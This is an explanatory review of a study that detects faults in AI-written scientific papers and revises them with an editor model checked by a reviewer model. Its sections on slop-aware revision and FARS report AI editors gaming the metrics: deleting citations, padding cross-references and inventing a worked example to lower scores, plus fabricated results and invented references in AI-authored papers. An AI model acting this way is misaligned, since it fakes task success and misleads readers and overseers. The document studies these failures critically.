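Such rules are crude. Citation isolation passes any sentence that cites two works, even if the sentence does not explain how they are related. It also flags a sentence that compares an earlier work only with the present paper, though readers may need that comparison.

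The overall score averages the measures in each group and then averages the three groups. When all six measures apply, each has a weight of one-sixth.

### 390 matched pairs

The researchers collected 390 AI papers in a benchmark called SciSlopBench and matched each with a human-written one. The AI papers came from two sources. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chose research questions, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers without human help, at about $1,120 each. SciSlopBench uses 143 of them. The other 247 are submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI to be the main author but allowed human co-authors. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), only 23.3% of submissions reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage.

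A human paper qualified only if a leading venue had accepted it. It also had to either date from 2024 or earlier or have almost no AI-written text according to Pangram, a commercial detector. The researchers chose the qualifying paper of the same type, such as a new method or a survey, that had the most similar research problem. They had to relax the rule for 62 Agents4Science papers on subjects such as physics and medicine, for which the pool had few close matches.

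This design makes the AI papers easier to identify, because only the human papers had to pass peer review. Agents4Science accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. Volunteer reviewers gave the FARS papers an average rating of 3.17, on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. A measure that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting AI authorship, lower quality or both. Adding rejected human papers to the benchmark would help distinguish between these explanations.

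### One measure beat the average of six

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a method gives the AI paper the more AI-like score, with half credit for ties. The last column shows how many AI papers a method flags when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of human papers.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | AI papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 64.8% |
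| Figure exposition | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 58.6% | 15.9% |
| Overall score | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars (text detector) | 68.7% | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer (AI reviewer) | 68.5% | 5.4% |

The overall score made 55% fewer errors than Binoculars, the best of the three text detectors tested. The researchers left out Pangram, which had a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror, because they had already used it to screen the newer human papers, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

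Cross-section references alone did better than all six measures together. Combining measures improves accuracy only if each adds useful information and the weights suit the task. Here, the argument graph has the same weight as cross-section references but is only a little better than chance. The evidence gap is always 0 or 1, so it can outweigh differences on several other measures:

| | Cross-section references | Redundancy | Argument graph | Citation isolation | Figure exposition | Evidence gap | Overall |
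|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI paper | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Human paper | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.52 |

In this invented pair, the human paper scores better on four measures and the same on a fifth, but worse overall because it contains no example.

Weights fitted to the 390 pairs might beat the single measure, but they would be tuned to recognise these AI papers. The measure that best identifies AI authorship also may not capture the most serious fault. A missing example can prevent a reader from seeing what a system did, which is worse than the inconvenience of a missing cross-reference. Keeping all six measures makes sense for revision, because an editor guided only by cross-section references would have no reason to fix the other faults.

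Some of the 90.5% may also come from how the researchers prepared the papers. They read the human papers from their source files but reconstructed 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. If the conversion lost cross-references, those papers would look worse than they were. For 18 papers available in both formats, the conversion recovered a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source, but the researchers report no similar check for cross-references. The published accuracies also pool the converted papers with the FARS papers, which did not need conversion.

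### The link with reviewers' ratings

To test whether the measures reflect quality, the researchers scored 1,177 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They converted each score into a probability of AI authorship, using the FARS pairs for calibration. This probability fell from 26% to 12% as the average reviewer rating rose from 2 to 9. In every year, rejected papers tended to score worse than accepted ones.

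Several of those years predate ChatGPT, so the measures must capture something other than the habits of recent language models. Among 680 submissions to ICLR 2026, those with worse scores also tended to receive lower ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution.

These correlations don't show that repairing the faults would improve a paper. Careful authors may both run better experiments and connect their sections better, in which case adding cross-references to a weak paper wouldn't improve its experiments. The researchers also chose papers from across the whole range of ratings, including every available one at the extremes, which probably makes the correlations look stronger than they would in a random sample of submissions.

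The FARS reviews suggest that better writing would have a limited effect. Tang and colleagues found that a paper's overall rating correlated at 0.74 with its contribution, 0.65 with its soundness and 0.45 with its presentation. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews and the writing in 20.2%, and revising only the manuscript cannot supply a missing experiment.

### How SciSlopHarness revises a paper

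The revision system, SciSlopHarness, works in up to three rounds:

1. *Locate.* The measures produce a list of faults and their positions, with up to eight of each kind.
2. *Edit.* Claude Haiku 4.5 gets the list and general advice on each kind of fault, and proposes replacements for specific passages. It may leave a listed fault alone if the repair would add nothing useful. It does not see the scores, the formulas or any human-written paper.
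3. *Review.* Claude Sonnet 5 compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code. If they support the whole change, it stays. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier paragraph.
4. *Check.* A program compares the new version with the original manuscript. A round breaks a preservation check if it adds or removes a cited work, loses a reported number, leaves a citation or cross-reference pointing to nothing, or takes the length outside 80% to 125% of the original.
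5. *Repeat.* The editor gets a new list of faults, along with the rejected edits and the reviewer's reasons.

For a method diagram, the editor lists unnecessary phrases, and an image model erases them and fills in the background.

The reviewer sees the original and revised text in full, but only the lines of the experiment records that contain a number used in the revised passage. It therefore has to check claims without numbers mainly against the manuscript. The researchers describe code only for the FARS papers, so for many Agents4Science papers the reviewer may have had little besides the manuscript to consult.

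### Better scores from worse edits

For comparison, the researchers tried *slop-aware revision*, in which the same editor model received the definitions, the locations of the faults and advice on fixing them, but no reviewer checked its work. In the prompt, they told the model not to invent anything or add references that the surrounding text did not use.

In one paper, a sentence in the introduction repeated the abstract and cited four earlier works. Slop-aware revision removed the repetition and all four citations, which reduced the redundancy score to zero but left the earlier works uncredited. SciSlopHarness reworded the sentence and kept the citations.

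Another paper had a table of threshold settings that no other section mentioned. Slop-aware revision added references to three sections, three tables and two figures to the conclusion, most of them without explaining what was there. SciSlopHarness added one reference to the table, next to the claim that the method is robust to the choice of threshold, and stated that every threshold of 32 or more in the table beat the standard method.

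A third paper reported only aggregate results. Slop-aware revision added a worked example about a rubber ball falling five metres, including a model's response. The example was in neither the manuscript nor the records, but it reduced the evidence gap from 1 to 0. The editor in SciSlopHarness also added an unsupported example, despite similar instructions, but the reviewer removed it. The final version states that the paper shows no individual cases. SciSlopHarness scores such a disclosure as 0.5.

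The researchers selected these examples, which therefore show how an editor can game the measures but not how often one does. Over-editing seems to have been common, because slop-aware revision pushed average scores for redundancy, cross-section references and citation isolation well below the human averages. A score of zero is not a sensible goal, since accepted human papers also leave many tables and figures without a reference from another section.

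### What each part of the system does

The researchers then removed parts of SciSlopHarness to see what each contributed. Distance here means how far the scores remain from those of human papers.

| Version | Distance | Rounds that broke a preservation check |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and positions, no review | 0.11 | 23% |
| Review only | 0.30 | 17% |
| Definitions and review, no positions | 0.25 | Not reported |
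| Full system | 0.17 | 0% |

The version without review damages the paper's citations, numbers, references or length in almost a quarter of the rounds. A developer who looked only at the distance would still choose it, because it scores better. The measured improvement is smaller with review because the review step rejects edits that lower a score without support.

Review was not enough without guidance, because a reviewer can reject a bad edit, but an editor that isn't told what to repair may never propose the right one.

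The comparison also suggests that the wording of the instructions matters. Slop-aware revision used definitions and positions but no reviewer, much like the version in the top row, yet it overshot the human averages by a wide margin. The editor in SciSlopHarness is instructed to make the smallest edit that works and to treat each listed fault as only a candidate for repair, which may explain part of the difference.

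A revision can pass every preservation check and still be unsound, because the checks would not catch a false sentence with no numbers or citations. The reviewer might miss it too, since it follows rules that largely match the checks. The editor and the reviewer are also both Claude models, so they may overlook the same errors.

### The 63% reduction

The main result compares SciSlopHarness with the best of four simpler methods. That method gave Claude Code, a programming agent, only a general request to improve the paper. All the methods used the same editor model. Each figure is the average score after three rounds minus the human average.

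| Measure | Before revision | Claude Code | Slop-aware revision | SciSlopHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro redundancy | +0.399 | +0.191 | −0.400 | +0.100 |
| Cross-section references | +0.201 | +0.180 | −0.660 | +0.078 |
| Argument graph | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.048 |
| Citation isolation | +0.289 | +0.188 | −0.411 | +0.085 |
| Figure exposition | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.089 |
| Evidence gap | +0.427 | +0.372 | +0.372 | +0.119 |
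| Total, ignoring signs | 1.780 | 1.395 | 2.307 | 0.519 |

The remaining gap is 0.519 for SciSlopHarness and 1.395 for Claude Code, which makes SciSlopHarness's gap 63% smaller (1 − 0.519/1.395). Compared with the unrevised papers, SciSlopHarness closed 71% of the gap and Claude Code closed 22%.

Three of the six measures make the comparison uneven. Only SciSlopHarness could edit images, so the other methods could not improve figure exposition. SciSlopHarness also gets half credit on the evidence gap for admitting that a paper has no example, and the general request to Claude Code did not suggest such an admission. The argument-graph average is identical before and after each of the simpler methods, even though the researchers show a paper in which slop-aware revision halved this score. This suggests that they did not measure the introductions again. On the other three measures, the gap falls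 from 0.559 to 0.263, a reduction of 53%.

The redundancy figures are also hard to take literally. No score can be below zero, so an average 0.400 below the human average would mean that at least 40% of sentences in accepted human papers mostly repeat earlier sections. The researchers may have rescaled the distances without describing how. They also don't define the distances in the test of the system's parts, and those distances don't match this scale.

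The more serious limitation is that the researchers used their own measures both to guide the edits and to judge the results. The study has no human evaluation of the revised papers, so it is unknown whether reviewers would find them clearer or rate them more highly. *RINI* (2026) applies a similar approach to research proposals and has people assess the revisions. It allows up to four small replacements, and a program restores the original proposal if an edit breaks the limits on position or size.

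Most papers in SciSlopBench are about computer science, and biology or history papers may use cross-references and diagrams differently. Both sources of AI papers date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer systems may produce different faults.

### When the records are wrong

Checking an edit against the experiment records helps only if the records are sound. Tang and colleagues report that reviewers of the FARS papers, who had access to the code, logs and raw outputs, flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%). Of the 282 reviews, 21 described fabricated results, and 64 described flaws in the experimental design, such as unfair comparisons. If an experiment gives one method more computing time than another, its log can be accurate and still support a false conclusion.

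SciSlopHarness can also leave in errors that checking the experiment records would reveal. It reviews only changed paragraphs, and its rules forbid the editor from changing a reported number. If the original paper reports 87% and the log shows 78%, correcting the paper would fail the check that original numbers are preserved.

Citations raise the same problem. Bianchi and colleagues searched automatically for every reference in the Agents4Science submissions, and only about 44% of the papers had no suspicious references. Some of the flagged references may be real works that the search missed, but a rule that keeps every cited work will also keep the invented ones.

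Rerunning the experiment is a stronger test. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five automated research systems. They reran each submitted solution and compared its score with the one in the paper, looked up the references, and checked whether the described method matched the code. In the worst-performing system on each check, only 42% of papers passed the score check, 21% of references were invented, and the method matched the code in only 20% of papers.

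ScientistOne links claims to evidence before it writes the paper. It first drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with a specific log line, score or source. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score matches the experiment, and a model looks for exaggeration and contradictions. After these checks, the system writes the paper and checks the claims again. In the audit, none of its 337 references was invented, all 12 scores that could be tested matched, and the method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers. The same team designed the system and the audit, so an independent audit would be more convincing.

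*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) tests a system that keeps ideas, code, experiments and claims linked as a study changes. The system's records were sufficient to verify claims more often than those of three other systems. Even with these records, separate checks were needed to find out which component caused an improvement or whether a result would hold on other benchmarks.

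### Similar systems outside science

An earlier system, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), revises ordinary text against evidence from the web. (Luyu Gao is not the Gao who led the study of over-optimization.) A language model turns a passage into questions, searches for answers and edits the passage where it disagrees with the evidence. In one example, the passage says that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes, and the system changes this to every two hours. It rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half the original text.

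RARR's evaluation gives separate scores for *attribution*, the share of sentences that the evidence supports, and *preservation*:

preservation = intent × (1 − characters changed / original length)

Intent is 1 if people judge that the revision fully keeps the original purpose, and 0 otherwise. Correcting 20 characters in a 200-character passage therefore gives a preservation score of 0.9 if the purpose is intact. An editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the passage with a retrieved document, but the preservation score would be close to zero. The preservation checks in SciSlopHarness address the same problem.

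In medicine, *LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) links each part of a hospital discharge summary to the patient's records so that experts can check and correct it. The corrected summaries then become training data. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to repeatedly check and edit notes about invented patients. It allows extra details if they are realistic and consistent with the invented patient's history, but such details would be fabrications in a real patient's notes.

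Medical systems have also had the kind of expert review that the revised scientific papers lack. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) used a program to break each summary into small claims and compare them with the patient's record, and a clinician reviewed the findings. Experts judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically consistent and rated completeness separately from accuracy.
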